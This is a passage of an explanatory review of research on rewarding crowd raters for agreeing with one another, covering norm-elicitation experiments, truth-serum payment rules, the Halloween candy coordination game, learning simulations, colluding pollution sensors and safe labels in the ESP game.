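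Houser and Xiao compared the game with self-classification and with standard content analysis. They argue that the game has advantages over both and that the rewards might explain them. This is plausible, but the game also changes who reads the messages, so we can't attribute all of its advantages to the rewards.

Other economists have used the game in many experiments, partly because anyone can rerun it with new evaluators. But Wegener notes that it becomes expensive with large sets of messages, and that many experimenters use fewer evaluators, which may make the labels less reliable. Repeating the game can show whether evaluators reliably converge on a label, but not whether they would have chosen a different one for a flat fee.

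### How much the money changes the ratings

Fallucchi, Fromell and Nosenzo (2026), in *Incentivizing social norm elicitation*, tested the effect of the bonus directly. In their first experiment, 1,105 people in the UK read three stories: a doctor ignores a beggar, a drug company raises a price after demand grows, and a student walks out of a coffee shop with a lost wallet. Everyone was asked to rate the behaviour as most other participants would. One randomly chosen group could earn £1 for each match, and the other group earned nothing extra.

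The bonus could add £3 to a base payment of 60p for about five minutes' work, so a trivial sum can't explain a weak result here. Ho and colleagues suspected that the 3-cent bonus in the website experiment was too small to have much effect.

Fallucchi and colleagues measured how long people took, whether they understood the instructions, and whether they remembered the time on a clock mentioned in the last story. They also reversed the rating scale without warning before that story, to catch people who were answering without paying attention. Response quality was slightly higher with the bonus, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Paid raters were also no more tolerant of profit-seeking, although some researchers had feared that thinking about money would make them so.

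Earlier comparisons had found much the same:

- Veselý (2015), in *Elicitation of normative and fairness judgments*, got virtually identical ratings from students with and without the bonus.
- König-Kersting (2024), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, found that ratings did not depend on how prominently the instructions presented the paid matching.
- Groenendyk and colleagues (2023), as Fallucchi and colleagues report, compared 467 paid and 494 unpaid raters on political norms and found only limited evidence that pay made the answers less noisy.
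- Huffman and colleagues (2024), also as Fallucchi and colleagues report, found no differences between paid and unpaid versions of several methods.

Some of these experiments were too small to rule out effects that a requester would care about. König-Kersting divided 1,228 people among 12 versions of the task, or about 100 per version. A comparison of two groups that size has a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations but will often miss a smaller one. Krupka and Weber scored the four ratings from −1 to 1. On that scale, 0.4 standard deviations is about 0.2 points for most actions that favour the person dividing the money, which is as large as the typical gap between giving and taking. The 2026 experiment had about 550 people per group and could detect differences less than half as large as 0.4 standard deviations, so its null result is more convincing.

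The second experiment, with 2,512 people, did find an effect. Participants first worked on a task and then rated how appropriate it would be to pay people according to their relative performance. Fallucchi and colleagues had randomly assigned some of them to gain from this pay rule and others to lose from it. Without a bonus for matching, those who stood to gain rated the rule as significantly more appropriate than those who stood to lose, but the bonus eliminated this gap.

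In this case the change was an improvement, because both groups were trying to predict the most common rating. That rating doesn't depend on whether the person predicting it gains or loses, so a gap between randomly assigned groups is a bias. The bonus gave people a reason to set their own interests aside. In *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015) likewise found that ratings elicited with the Krupka–Weber procedure were the same whether raters divided the money, received it or had no stake in it.

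When a task asks workers for their own opinions, the same change could be a loss, because a researcher may want to know that people hurt by a pay rule object to it more than others do.

### Asking for a prediction instead of an opinion

Both groups in the first 2026 experiment were trying to match other people, so the experiment separates the effect of money from that of the instruction. A requester who adds an agreement bonus to the question "Do you find this comment offensive?" changes both the pay and, in effect, the instruction, because the bonus gives raters a reason to predict what others will say.

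In König-Kersting's results, people who reported their personal beliefs for no extra pay gave qualitatively the same answers as people who were paid for matching others' answers. The personal questions covered both what respondents thought was appropriate and what they believed others thought. This is some evidence that, at least in these scenarios, asking for a paid prediction instead of an opinion has little effect on the overall pattern of answers.

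This suggests that a bonus doesn't always make raters abandon their own views. But König-Kersting's 2021 working paper reports that participants gave sensible answers whether or not they understood the task or how they would earn money. The bonus may therefore have done no harm because some participants rated the behaviour as they saw it, unaffected by the bonus.

In these scenarios, a person's honest opinion can also easily match their prediction of what others will say. Most people think an even split is fine and keeping everything is bad, and they expect others to agree. The two answers differ for someone who spots a coded insult that most raters would miss. Group averages can also hide such cases. If ten people in a hundred give up a minority view and another ten adopt it, the distribution of ratings stays the same.

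### Matching on something other than the judgement

Raters paid to match could also ignore the question and coordinate on any feature that stands out. In *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms*, Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2020) added such a feature to the scale, a row of faces from a red frown for "very inappropriate" to a green smile for "very appropriate".

They first ran a pilot to check that people could use the faces to coordinate their answers. Participants saw only the four faces and could earn $2 by choosing the same one as most others. When all the faces were the same size, 78% chose the green smile, and 88% did when it was slightly larger than the rest.

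In the main experiment, 773 Mechanical Turk workers rated the ways of dividing $10 and could earn a $2 bonus for matching the most common rating. One group saw the ordinary scale, one saw four equal faces, and one saw the enlarged smile. The table shows how many in each group chose "very appropriate", the answer next to the smile.

| Amount given to the stranger | No faces | Equal faces | Larger smile |
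|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4% | 3% | 5% |
| $3 | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| $5 | 86% | 81% | 80% |
| $7 | 40% | 54% | 49% |
| $8 | 38% | 54% | 53% |
| $10 | 37% | 53% | 52% |

The smile had no detectable effect on ratings of actions that left the stranger with half the money or less, where raters largely agreed. On very generous gifts, it raised the share of "very appropriate" ratings by around 15 percentage points. Raters were already split on these gifts. Without faces, 37% called giving away the full $10 very appropriate and 34% called it very inappropriate. Someone trying to guess the majority answer therefore had almost no basis for choosing, and may have relied on the smile.

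It is less clear that the bonus caused the shift, because everyone in this experiment could earn it, and a smiling face may make an answer more attractive even to people who don't care about matching. Enlarging the smile should have made it easier for people to match on that answer, but it added nothing to the effect of the equal faces.

The published version, *The coordinating power of social norms* (2021), covers two series of experiments with more than 3,000 participants and concludes that the method is robust, especially when the norm is clear. König-Kersting cites work by Lane and colleagues (2023) that also found the method largely robust to other answers that people could coordinate on. In their 2026 paper, Fallucchi and colleagues added such an answer to the story about the beggar by mentioning an article the doctor had read. They found no sign that paid raters used it more than unpaid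 ones.

Together, these experiments make it unlikely that a modest bonus will lead one-off raters to look for irrelevant cues on items where most people agree. They give less assurance about contested items, so a requester who collects several labels on borderline comments should avoid default answers, highlighted buttons and other features that could sway an undecided rater, whether or not the rater is trying to match others.

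### Telling people that honest answers earn more

The second line of research studies how to get people to give their own answers. When Prelec proposed the Bayesian Truth Serum, he suggested that researchers could simply assure people that they would earn the most by telling the truth, without explaining the formula. Most experiments on the method have followed this advice.

Lehmann describes five experiments in which Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked participants which names and technical terms they recognised from a list. Some items were invented, so claiming to recognise one was a sign of exaggeration or carelessness. Participants who were told that honest answers would score best claimed to recognise fewer items and were better at spotting the invented ones. In some versions, participants earned money for every item they claimed to recognise, which led to many more false claims. Also telling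 them that honest answers would score best removed almost all of this increase.

Another experiment asked about giving to charity. People whose donations were real gave 44% of their earnings, while people asked only what they would donate said 77%. With the honesty statement, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%.

The honesty statement had a smaller effect in a similar experiment by Barrage and Lee (2010), which Lehmann also reviews. 40% of students voted to donate money when the vote was binding, compared with 81% when it was hypothetical and 66% when it was hypothetical but came with the honesty statement. The statement therefore closed a little over a third of the gap, compared with about nine tenths in Weaver and Prelec's experiment. Warning students that people tend to exaggerate their generosity worked just as well.

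Frank, Cebrian and colleagues tested the statement on thousands of Mechanical Turk workers in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017). In one experiment, workers flipped a coin five times in private and earned a cent for every head they reported. Some also read that MIT researchers had developed an algorithm for detecting truth-telling, and that the top-scoring third of participants would earn an extra 50 cents.

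If everyone had reported honestly, about 50% of reports would have been tails. Without the statement, 43% were tails, which implies that people reported roughly one in seven of their tails as heads. With the statement, 47% were tails, which implies about one in 17. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Even under the pessimistic assumption that each person's five reports were either all honest or all dishonest, a gap this large between groups of around 1,800 and 2,000 people would have a p-value of about 0.01. Frank and colleagues also ran control groups with higher pay and found that the extra money alone did not make people more honest.

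In all these experiments, the researchers knew which way people would be tempted to lie, so they could count a drop in reported heads or imaginary donations as an improvement without an answer key for each person. John and colleagues (2012) likewise treated a small rise in the number of psychologists admitting to questionable research practices as a sign of greater honesty, since few people would confess to something they hadn't done. With offensiveness labels, researchers don't know which way raters would be tempted to lie. If a bonus changes the share of comments that raters call offensive, the direction of the change therefore doesn't show whether the labels are more honest.

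### Testing the statement or testing the payment rule

Lehmann objects that most of these studies do not test the Bayesian Truth Serum. Participants read a claim that honesty pays but cannot check it, so their answers would presumably have been the same if the researchers had never calculated a score. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and compares it to the "bogus pipeline", a technique in which psychologists tell people they are connected to a lie detector. Frank and colleagues concede that the threat of an honesty-measuring algorithm may explain the improvement in the group that saw no scores, and that the threat of an angry god might have worked equally well.

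The coin experiment shows that the rule itself may matter little. The Bayesian Truth Serum works only if a person's own answer is evidence about other people's answers, and one person's coin toss is not evidence about anyone else's. The rule therefore gives an honest participant no particular reason to report tails. Frank and colleagues found that people who reported more heads also expected more heads from others. They see this as support for the rule's assumption, but cheats who assume that everybody cheats would produce the same pattern.

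The same objection applies to the Bayesian Truth Serum text in the website experiment by Shaw, Horton and Chen.

Lehmann also thinks the statement is potentially deceptive. Under the Bayesian Truth Serum, honesty earns the most only if other people are honest and the rule's assumptions about their beliefs hold, and researchers can't promise either in advance. In a study of energy forecasts by Zhou and colleagues (2019), an expert would have received a high score for predicting that Australian oil prices would rise by 11–25% or by more than 50%, but a negative score for predicting a rise between those ranges. Anyone who sincerely held the middle view would have earned more by misreporting it. If researchers make the statement often enough, participants may learn to distrust their instructions.

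### What people learn from seeing their scores

Some experiments come closer to testing the rule because participants could see how it scored their answers. In Weaver and Prelec's third experiment, participants read nothing about honesty but saw their Bayesian Truth Serum score after each question. They claimed to recognise fewer invented names as the survey went on. False claims also declined over time in the second experiment, which combined the scores with the honesty statement.

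Participants can learn this from the scores the rule gives them. Suppose people predict, on average, that 10% of participants will claim to recognise an invented name, and only 5% do. A claim then scores ln(0.05/0.10) = −0.69, while a denial scores ln(0.95/0.90) = 0.05. Someone who keeps claiming to recognise invented names will see their score fall and may work out why. But this depends on how other people behave. If 20% had made the claim, it would have scored ln(0.20/0.10) = +0.69, and the feedback would have encouraged more false claims.

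Lehmann considers this weak evidence that the rule itself makes people more truthful. A decline over the course of a survey can have other causes. For example, participants may gradually realise that the list contains fakes and become more careful, whatever their score.

Frank and colleagues tested the honesty statement with and without live scores. Workers earned a cent for each spot they reported on five dice rolls, and both versions made their reports more honest than the control group's. Adding the scores brought the distribution of individual reported rolls slightly closer to that of fair dice, but the difference was not significant, so most of the gain came from the statement.

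The scores did visibly affect what workers asked for when they set their own pay. Workers chose a payment between 10 cents and $1 for a short quiz on state capitals, which they then had to take for that amount. Fewer asked for the full dollar with the honesty statement than without it. When live scores appeared as well, a new cluster asked for 80 cents and fewer asked for 50 cents.

Frank and colleagues interpret this as better information about what the work was worth, but herding is at least as likely an explanation. The screen showed each option's current score before people chose, so a worker could pick whichever price was scoring well without thinking about what they would accept. This makes the display a poor model for a labelling job. Weaver and Prelec showed scores only after an answer, which gives people less opportunity to copy.

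Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2022) ran an experiment without the honesty statement. Lehmann regards it as a test of the payment rule itself, because the researchers explained the payments in full and gave no hint that honesty was best. Participants guessed which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the "true" one. They could draw a marble from the true box for a clue, but only after completing an extra unpaid task.

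One group received a flat fee, one earned money for correct guesses, and one earned money based on other participants' answers, under a version of a Bayesian Market. In this market, people who answer "yes" in effect buy an asset whose value is the share of participants who say yes, and people who answer "no" sell it. The Bayesian Market group did significantly more of the extra tasks than the flat-fee group, but fewer than the group paid for correct guesses. Participants who did the extra tasks also made better guesses.

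This is good evidence that a payment based only on other people's answers can make people work harder to find out the truth. It is weaker evidence about opinions, because the question about the marbles had a correct answer and nobody had an unusual view to protect.

### Questions that give people no reason to lie

Annotators don't usually earn more for one label than another, so the experiments closest to their situation are those with no built-in incentive to misreport. The effects in these experiments are smaller and less consistent.

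Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022) asked people about their own health, well-being and knowledge of languages. According to Lehmann, one group received a flat fee, while the other read the honesty statement and earned money under the Bayesian Truth Serum. The two groups' answers did not differ. The researchers then repeated the survey with one answer already selected, which made people more likely to choose that answer. This effect was slightly weaker in the group with the statement and the payment, probably because these people put a little more effort into choosing. That extra effort would help on any labelling task where careless workers accept the default.

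Experiments with philosophical questions have produced conflicting results. Schoenegger (2023) found that the honesty statement significantly changed the answers to four of seven questions. Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022) found no effect in a follow-up registered report, a study whose methods reviewers approve before the data are collected. Lehmann points out that the two studies used different questions, so it is hard to say why their results differ. Even the positive result shows only that the answers changed, and nobody can check whether the new answers were closer to what people believed.

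A study of willingness to pay for solar panels in Warsaw has the same limitation. Zawojska and Krawczyk (2022) used choice-matching, a rule that ties each person's reward to the answers of people who responded like them on a second question. Under this rule, residents said they would pay significantly more than a control group did. Because the panels were hypothetical, the researchers couldn't tell which figure was more accurate. The rule also assumed that people who value solar panels would want to spend more on planting trees. Only 54% of participants thought these preferences went together, and 25% thought the opposite.

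Timko and colleagues (2023) tested the Peer Truth Serum, which pays workers more for matching others on rarer answers, with online workers answering questions about themselves. They explained the basic features of the rule instead of just telling workers that honesty pays, and Lehmann reports a small but significant improvement in data quality. They also checked comprehension, but Lehmann doubts that this shows whether workers understood the rule itself.

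### Lehmann's verdict

Lehmann concludes that the evidence for these payment rules is too thin to recommend them yet to researchers, companies or governments. The honesty statement has a better record, with small but fairly consistent gains in accuracy. Lehmann would still compare any rule with simply paying people a flat fee to answer, which most researchers do and which usually works well enough.

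Lehmann attributes the thin evidence largely to the complexity of the rules, and those with the best theoretical guarantees tend to be the most complex. Many experiments, including that of Frank and colleagues, also replace the exact payments with a fixed bonus for the top scorers, which can remove the incentive to be honest. However, Lehmann thinks data labelling may suit the theory better than most uses, because all the workers react to the same single item.

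The complaint about complexity mostly doesn't apply to plain agreement payments, because "you earn £1 if you choose the most common rating" is easy to understand. The 2026 experiments by Fallucchi and colleagues, published after Lehmann's review, provide the kind of large randomised comparison with unpaid answers that Lehmann called for. The payments did little to make participants more careful but clearly reduced self-serving answers, on a task where the goal was to predict the majority.

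To learn how the same bonus affects opinions, an experimenter would have to ask raters for their own reactions, offer a random half the bonus for agreeing, and later ask everyone about the same items again without the bonus. Raters who had hidden a reaction to earn the bonus might then report it, while those who had only read more carefully should give the same answer both times.

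## Experiments and simulations in which people could learn to coordinate

Most participants in the experiments described so far worked for a few minutes and never saw how others answered. Annotators who label thousands of items for the same requester have time to notice which labels earn the bonus. If the bonus depends only on agreement, annotators earn more when they all give the same label than when they answer honestly, and they may eventually discover this.

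### The candy game

Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this in *Trick or Treat* (2014) with a game on Mechanical Turk. Players read a story about children who visit one of two equally likely houses on Halloween without knowing which. At house A, 20% of the candies are M&M's and the rest are gummy bears, while at house B 70% are M&M's. Each child secretly gets one candy. A clown then asks all the children what they received and pays each one based on their own claim and the others'.

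The house stands for an item, the candy for a rater's impression of it, and the claim for a label. M&M's make up 45% of the candies. A child with M&M's can work out that another child has a 59% chance of having them too, and for gummy bears the chance is 66%. Both figures are above one half, so honesty is an equilibrium even when the reward is for plain agreement.

Players stayed in groups of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of what the others had claimed in earlier rounds. Everyone received $1 for taking part, plus a bonus equal to their average reward per round. Before playing, they worked through an 11-page tutorial and had to score at least 80% on a quiz. In all, 1,988 people played 861 games.

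Gao and colleagues tried four payment rules. Two of them, for groups of three, compared each player with one randomly chosen partner:

- **M&M's pay most.** If both players claimed M&M's, each got $1.50, and if both claimed gummy bears, $1.20. When the claims differed, the player who claimed gummy bears got 30 cents and the one who claimed M&M's got 10.
- **Equal pay.** Any match paid $1.50 and any mismatch 10 cents. This is a plain agreement payment with a fixed 10 cents added.

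The other two rules were for groups of four and took all three partners' claims into account. Under the "unstable unanimity" rule, a player in a unanimous group could always earn more by switching. Under the "low-paid unanimity" rule, unanimous claims were an equilibrium but paid only 15 cents. The table gives the payments in dollars.

| Partners who claim M&M's | Unstable unanimity: claim M&M's | Unstable unanimity: claim gummy bears | Low-paid unanimity: claim M&M's | Low-paid unanimity: claim gummy bears |
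|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

A fifth set of players earned a flat 90 cents a round and played alone.

### How the games ended

A player who has M&M's and claims M&M's may be honest, or may claim M&M's every time. To tell the two apart, Gao and colleagues used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers an unseen state from a series of visible actions. The unseen state was the player's strategy, described by the probability of claiming M&M's when holding M&M's and the probability of claiming M&M's when holding gummy bears. Perfect honesty is (1, 0), and always claiming M&M's is (1, 1).

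The researchers fitted four strategies to the data for each payment rule, without specifying the strategies in advance. When M&M's paid most, three of the four were close to honesty (0.99, 0.04), always claiming M&M's (1.00, 0.99) and always claiming gummy bears (0.13, 0.09). The researchers then estimated which strategy each player used in each round. A simpler method that compared the claims directly with each equilibrium gave almost identical results.

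| Payment rule | Average reward if all are honest | Where games ended |
|---|---|---|
| M&M's pay most | $0.91 | About 46% on all M&M's, 5% on honesty |
| Equal pay | $0.98 | 36% on all gummy bears, under 4% on honesty |
| Unstable unanimity | $0.91 | Under 5% on a stable three-to-one split, none on honesty |
| Low-paid unanimity | $0.50 | Under 2% on all M&M's, none on honesty |
| Flat pay, playing alone | $0.90 | Two thirds of players honest throughout |

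When M&M's paid most, the share of games in which everybody claimed M&M's rose from 8% at the start to about 46%. A third of the players made this claim throughout and another third switched to it. The average reward was $1.13, well above what honest groups would have earned.

Equal pay was meant to make coordination harder, since neither candy was the obvious choice. Twice as many players started out honest, but groups then settled on gummy bears, the slightly more common candy. In the exit survey, players said they did this deliberately after realising others were more likely to have gummy bears.

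One player who always claimed gummy bears was enough to start the change. With two honest partners, a player holding M&M's could expect 92 cents for reporting M&M's and 68 cents for claiming gummy bears. If one of those partners always claimed gummy bears, the expected payment fell to 51 cents for the honest report and rose to $1.09 for the false one.

The two rules for groups of four prevented most groups from settling on one answer but didn't make players honest. Under unstable unanimity, more than half the players used a strategy close to claiming a candy at random, and players earned slightly less on average than they would have by being honest. Under low-paid unanimity, 26% of the players always claimed M&M's by the end.

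The result for low-paid unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule barely rewarded players for being honest about gummy bears. With honest partners, a player holding M&M's could expect 62 cents for an honest claim and 31 cents for a false one, but a player holding gummy bears could expect 39 cents and 37 cents. Always claiming M&M's to honest partners therefore cost a player only about a cent a round on average. Unstable unanimity rewarded honesty about either candy by about 17 cents a round, but players may have found the table too confusing to see this.

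### How much the game resembles labelling work

Lehmann objects that honesty took no effort in this game, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Players already knew which candy they had, so naming it took less thought than inventing a lie, whereas a rater on flat pay can save time by not reading. The high rate of honesty under flat pay is therefore weak evidence of how workers would behave on tasks that take effort.

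But raters also have more reason to coordinate when labeling takes effort, because if they all write "not offensive", they collect the bonus without reading. The objection weakens the case for flat pay more than it weakens the evidence that people can settle on the same answer for every item.

The instructions may have encouraged misreporting. They explained that players could claim either candy and that the clown couldn't check. Gao and colleagues chose this neutral wording because Mechanical Turk workers tend to associate misreporting with rejection. Real labelling guidelines ask for correct labels, and the proofreading experiment by Ho and colleagues suggested that workers worry about rejection, so some people who would misreport in the game would label comments honestly. Still, most players on flat pay were honest in the same kind of game, so permission to misreport probably wasn't enough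 by itself to make most people do it.

Unlike the other players, those on flat pay also played alone, without seeing anyone else's claims, so the comparison mixes the effect of the payment with the effect of being in a group. Groups on flat pay who could see each other's claims would have separated the two. Gao and colleagues also ran the five versions one after another, using the early results to design the later ones, so different kinds of workers may have taken part. The contrast is still fairly realistic for a requester choosing between ordinary flat pay and a bonus, because annotators on flat pay often work alone.

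Fixed groups and a visible history are less common in crowdsourcing. A requester on a large platform can compare a worker with a different stranger on every item and keep everyone's labels private. Small in-house teams are closer to the candy game, since the same few people may label the same batches for weeks and can discuss what earns the bonus.

Players also knew the exact share of each candy in advance, which raters would have to learn from experience. A rater who finds a comment offensive may want to say so even if it costs a few cents, but players had no similar reason to care which candy a clown thought they received.

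### Paying people to look for information

The result was more encouraging in an experiment where participants had to work for information. *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) gives the details of this two-box experiment, which Lehmann reviewed. The 210 participants were given ten pairs of boxes containing yellow and blue balls. A coin flip had determined which box in each pair was the "actual" one, and participants tried to pick it. They could see one ball from the actual box if they counted the zeros in a grid of digits.

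In one pair, the two boxes held 120 yellow and 80 blue balls between them. The left box had more than 60 of the yellow balls and the right box more than 40 of the blue ones. Under peer betting, a participant who picked a box earned, in pence,

percentage of other participants who picked it − its price.

The price was 60 for the left box and 40 for the right. If 82% of the others picked the left box, picking it earned 22p and picking the right box lost 22p. A second group gained 20p for picking the correct box and lost 20p for picking the other. A third group received a flat fee.

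Participants were 14 to 16 percentage points more likely to do the counting under peer betting than under the flat fee, and 23 points more likely under the accuracy payment. The estimate for peer betting is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 27 points. Participants who saw a yellow ball usually picked the left box, and those who saw a blue ball usually picked the right box. Those who skipped the counting didn't converge on one box either.

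This doesn't show that plain agreement would have worked, because peer betting subtracts the share of picks that participants expected beforehand. Suppose participants believe that the left box in the example holds 80 yellow and 20 blue balls, and the right box 40 yellow and 60 blue. If others draw a ball and follow its colour, doing the same earns 8p on average, before subtracting the effort of counting. With a plain agreement payment, honest participants would match each other 60% of the time, but someone who always picked the left box without counting would match them just as often, so the payment would give participants no reason to count.

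The participants also had little opportunity to coordinate. They saw each pair once, and their earnings depended on a whole group's picks, so they couldn't learn from one pair what would pay on the next. Coordination could have been very profitable. If all but one of a group of 70 had picked the right box in the example, each of those 69 would have earned about 59p. The theoretical version of the rule cancels the bets when everybody gives the same answer, but not if even one person disagrees.

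In a second study, Baillon and colleagues applied peer betting to questions about people's own experience. In two weekly surveys in autumn 2020, 642 students in the UK reported whether they had recently been in situations that Covid guidelines advised against, such as standing too close to others in a queue. Under peer betting, "true" paid off if more people gave that answer than in the previous week's survey.

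In the version that asked whether a situation had occurred at least once, peer betting raised the share of "true" answers by about 11 percentage points in the first week and 8 in the second, compared with a flat fee. Showing the previous week's figures without a bet had no clear effect. Baillon and colleagues interpret the increase as people remembering or admitting more, which is plausible because "true" was the mildly embarrassing answer.

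Some participants may have been speculating instead. The first week's prices came from a survey with no bonus, so anyone who expected the bets to increase admissions had a reason to answer "true" whatever they had done. If enough people did this, they would all profit. This explanation fits the second week less well, because those prices came from people who had already been betting.

### Which strategies spread among simulated learners

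Simulations can follow a population for much longer than an experiment. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, model workers who gradually switch to whatever has been paying better. The share of workers using a strategy changes at the rate

current share × (the strategy's average pay − the population's average pay).

One of their test cases has the same numbers as the batch in which half the comments are offensive. Suppose 60% of the raters are honest, 40% always write "not offensive", and each match earns one point. Honest raters earn 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.67 points on average, while the others earn 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.73. Always writing "not offensive" therefore spreads, and its advantage grows as more raters do it. Honest rating takes over only if more than 69% of the raters are honest at the start.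 If the other raters always write "offensive" instead, the threshold is 65%.

Shnayder and colleagues ran such simulations for 104 peer-grading questions from online courses. For each question, they used 100 random starting mixes of strategies and measured how often honesty took over. Plain agreement and the original peer-prediction method could be very unstable even where honesty was an equilibrium. Correlated Agreement, which corrects for chance agreement and counts related labels as matches, was the most reliable in this setting. With two positively correlated labels, Dasgupta and Ghosh's simpler correction led to honesty from every starting mix.

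Another rule, which pays according to how much more common an answer is on one item than across the batch, did equally well with unlimited peers. But it did much worse with three peers per item, a typical number in online courses, and even 16 peers did not remove the problem. A rule with good theoretical properties can therefore fail when the requester can afford only a few labels per item.

The simulated learners also behaved differently from real people. Under Jurca and Faltings's rule, which rewards matching all but one of the other reports, the simulated populations settled close to unanimity, but most players facing a similar rule in the candy game claimed candies more or less at random. The simulations also leave out chance variation and small groups, and assume that the grades students gave were roughly honest. So the large gap between plain agreement and Correlated Agreement is more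 believable than the exact success rate of either.

The simulated workers chose from a short list of strategies, such as grading honestly or always giving the same grade. Rewarding plain agreement looks even worse when workers can choose any cut-off between "low" and "high", as in the bell-curve example of Frongillo and colleagues.

Other simulations also give reasons for caution about the corrected rules. Burrell and Schoenebeck found that a rule's theoretical resistance to strategic reporting was a rather unreliable predictor of its performance in their simulated classes. Shnayder and Parkes (2016), in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, ran simulations on three million peer assessments and found that effort raised pay relatively little under any of the rules, because graders disagreed so often. A rule that removes the profit from coordination can therefore still leave people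 with little reason to work hard.

### Learners who remember what would have paid

Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, study two workers who track how much each strategy would have earned so far. The workers label one item per round. Each gains a point for matching the partner's label on the current item and loses a point for matching the partner's label on the previous one. This is a round-by-round version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

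A worker who always writes "offensive" gains a point whenever the partner writes "offensive", but loses it in the next round for matching the partner's previous label. The worker's total therefore stays between minus one and one, however long the job lasts. Honest labels can build a growing lead once the partner is mostly honest too. Under plain agreement, a worker who always gave the same answer would keep accumulating points because there is no such deduction.

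Feng and colleagues prove that if both workers increasingly favour the strategy with the highest total reward, they eventually either both report honestly or both reverse every label. Reversed labels match just as often as honest ones, but a requester who knows which label should be more common can detect the reversal. A revised version of the paper adds the condition that workers must abandon inferior strategies quickly enough as the best strategy's lead grows. It also explains that the original simulations do not verify the theorem, because their data broke its assumptions.

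Economists and computer scientists often make a weaker assumption about learners, that they have "no regret", meaning that in the long run they do about as well as they would have with the best single strategy. Feng and colleagues prove that no payment rule based on a limited number of recent rounds can guarantee honesty from all such learners. Two workers could agree on a sequence of labels in advance, ignore the items and still have no regret.

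The positive result also assumes that workers form an impression of every item, even when they don't report it, so they can always work out what they would have earned by reporting honestly. A rater who has stopped reading comments can't work this out, so they might never discover that reading had become worthwhile.

### Pollution sensors that collude

Radanovic and colleagues simulated collusion under the batch version of the Peer Truth Serum, which pays more for matches on labels rare in the batch. They used hourly nitrogen dioxide levels for 116 locations in Strasbourg over four weeks, drawn from real measurements and a physical model. Each simulated sensor reported pollution as low, medium, high or extra high, and its score depended on whether its report matched the report from a similar location nearby.

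Honest sensors scored 6.78 points on average. When all the sensors merged the four levels into two, reporting "low" for low or medium and "high" for the rest, the average fell to 2.32. Merging levels produces more matches but makes each reported level more common, so each match earns fewer points. When every sensor always reported "low", they all scored 0.

The researchers chose these strategies, so the simulation shows which ones earn more points, not which ones people would discover. It also leaves out a more profitable kind of collusion. If every sensor in the northern half of the city always reported "high" and every sensor in the southern half always reported "low", nearly all of them would match the neighbour they were compared with. Each match would earn 10 × (1/0.5 − 1) = 10 points, more than the average for honest reporting. Location is a shared signal that takes little effort to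 use, as a comment's length could be in a labelling job.

Moving the sensors around made the scores fairer. With fixed locations, a sensor that reported at random while the others were honest averaged up to 27 points, far more than a typical honest sensor. When the simulation assigned locations at random every hour, no random reporter averaged more than 3.7 points, and every honest sensor averaged at least 4. A requester can get a similar benefit by varying which workers label which items.

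### What makes coordination likely

Playing repeatedly with the same partners gives workers a reason to start a convention. Under equal pay in the candy game, a player who always claims gummy bears while both partners are honest earns 87 cents a round instead of 98. In a single round, the player gets nothing in return for that loss. But if the partners start doing the same after five rounds, each player earns $1.50 a round for the remaining 15, and the first player averages $1.34 over all 20 rounds. Changing the partners after every item would remove most of this gain, because the player might never meet the same partners again. Gao and colleagues suggest testing random rematching in future work.

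Workers also need feedback to see that a convention is forming. A requester can reveal other people's labels without meaning to. If there are only two possible labels, a worker who learns immediately whether an item earned the bonus also learns which label the peer chose. One payment at the end of a large batch reveals much less, although a worker who does many batches could still compare the totals.

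The danger is greater with few peers, because one person can change which strategy pays best. If half the comments in a batch are offensive and the requester compares each rater with one random teammate, one person who always writes "not offensive" gives honest teammates a reason to do the same in any fixed team of up to four. In a large pool, more than 31% of the raters would have to shirk before honest raters had that reason.

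Skewed labels make the problem worse. When 20% of the comments are offensive, one such person is enough to get a team of up to nine to adopt the convention. When 10% are offensive, nobody has to start it, since each rater already gains by withholding the rarer label. Even a small skew can help people choose a convention, as when players settled on the candy that made up 55% of the total. More possible answers should make coordinating harder, which Shnayder and colleagues suggest is one reason workers who counted devices in a photograph didn't seem to coordinate.

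If reading takes a lot of effort, raters have more to gain from giving the same answer every time, but the requester also has more to gain from a bonus that gets them to read. If honest labeling takes little effort, most people may be honest without a bonus, as in the candy game, and paying for agreement mainly gives them a reason to stop. Judging a one-line comment is nearly as easy as naming a candy. A requester who already gets careful labels on such comments has little to gain from an agreement bonus, especially if the same few people will work together for weeks.

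## What happened in systems that score people by agreement

Players of the ESP game, which introduced agreement scoring, had far longer to find shortcuts than players of the candy game. Von Ahn and Dabbish report that in the first four months, 33 people each played more than 1,000 games, or over 50 hours. Jain and Parkes (2013) report in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* that by July 2008 at least 200,000 people had played and produced more than 50 million labels. Players earned points, not money, but they could score only by agreeing with a stranger.

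### Safe words in the ESP game

A player who recognises an oak has a better chance of matching a partner with "tree", "leaves" or "green" than with "oak". Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, use this example to explain the labels they found on about 14,500 images from Google's version of the game. More than 10% of the taboo words, the labels that earlier pairs had agreed on, were colours. Of the 496 images labelled "guy", 81% also had the label "man", and of the 85 labelled "clouds", 68% also had "sky". These labels were correct but added little that a search engine could use.

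To test how predictable the labels remained despite the taboo words, Robertson and colleagues wrote a program that played without any access to the image. It estimated the next label *t* from the taboo words alone, using

P(*t* comes next) ∝ (how common *t* is overall) × (for each taboo word, how often that word is already there when *t* is added).

When "car" and "suv" were taboo, for example, the program tried "wheels", "vehicle" and "truck", and matched its human partner on "truck".

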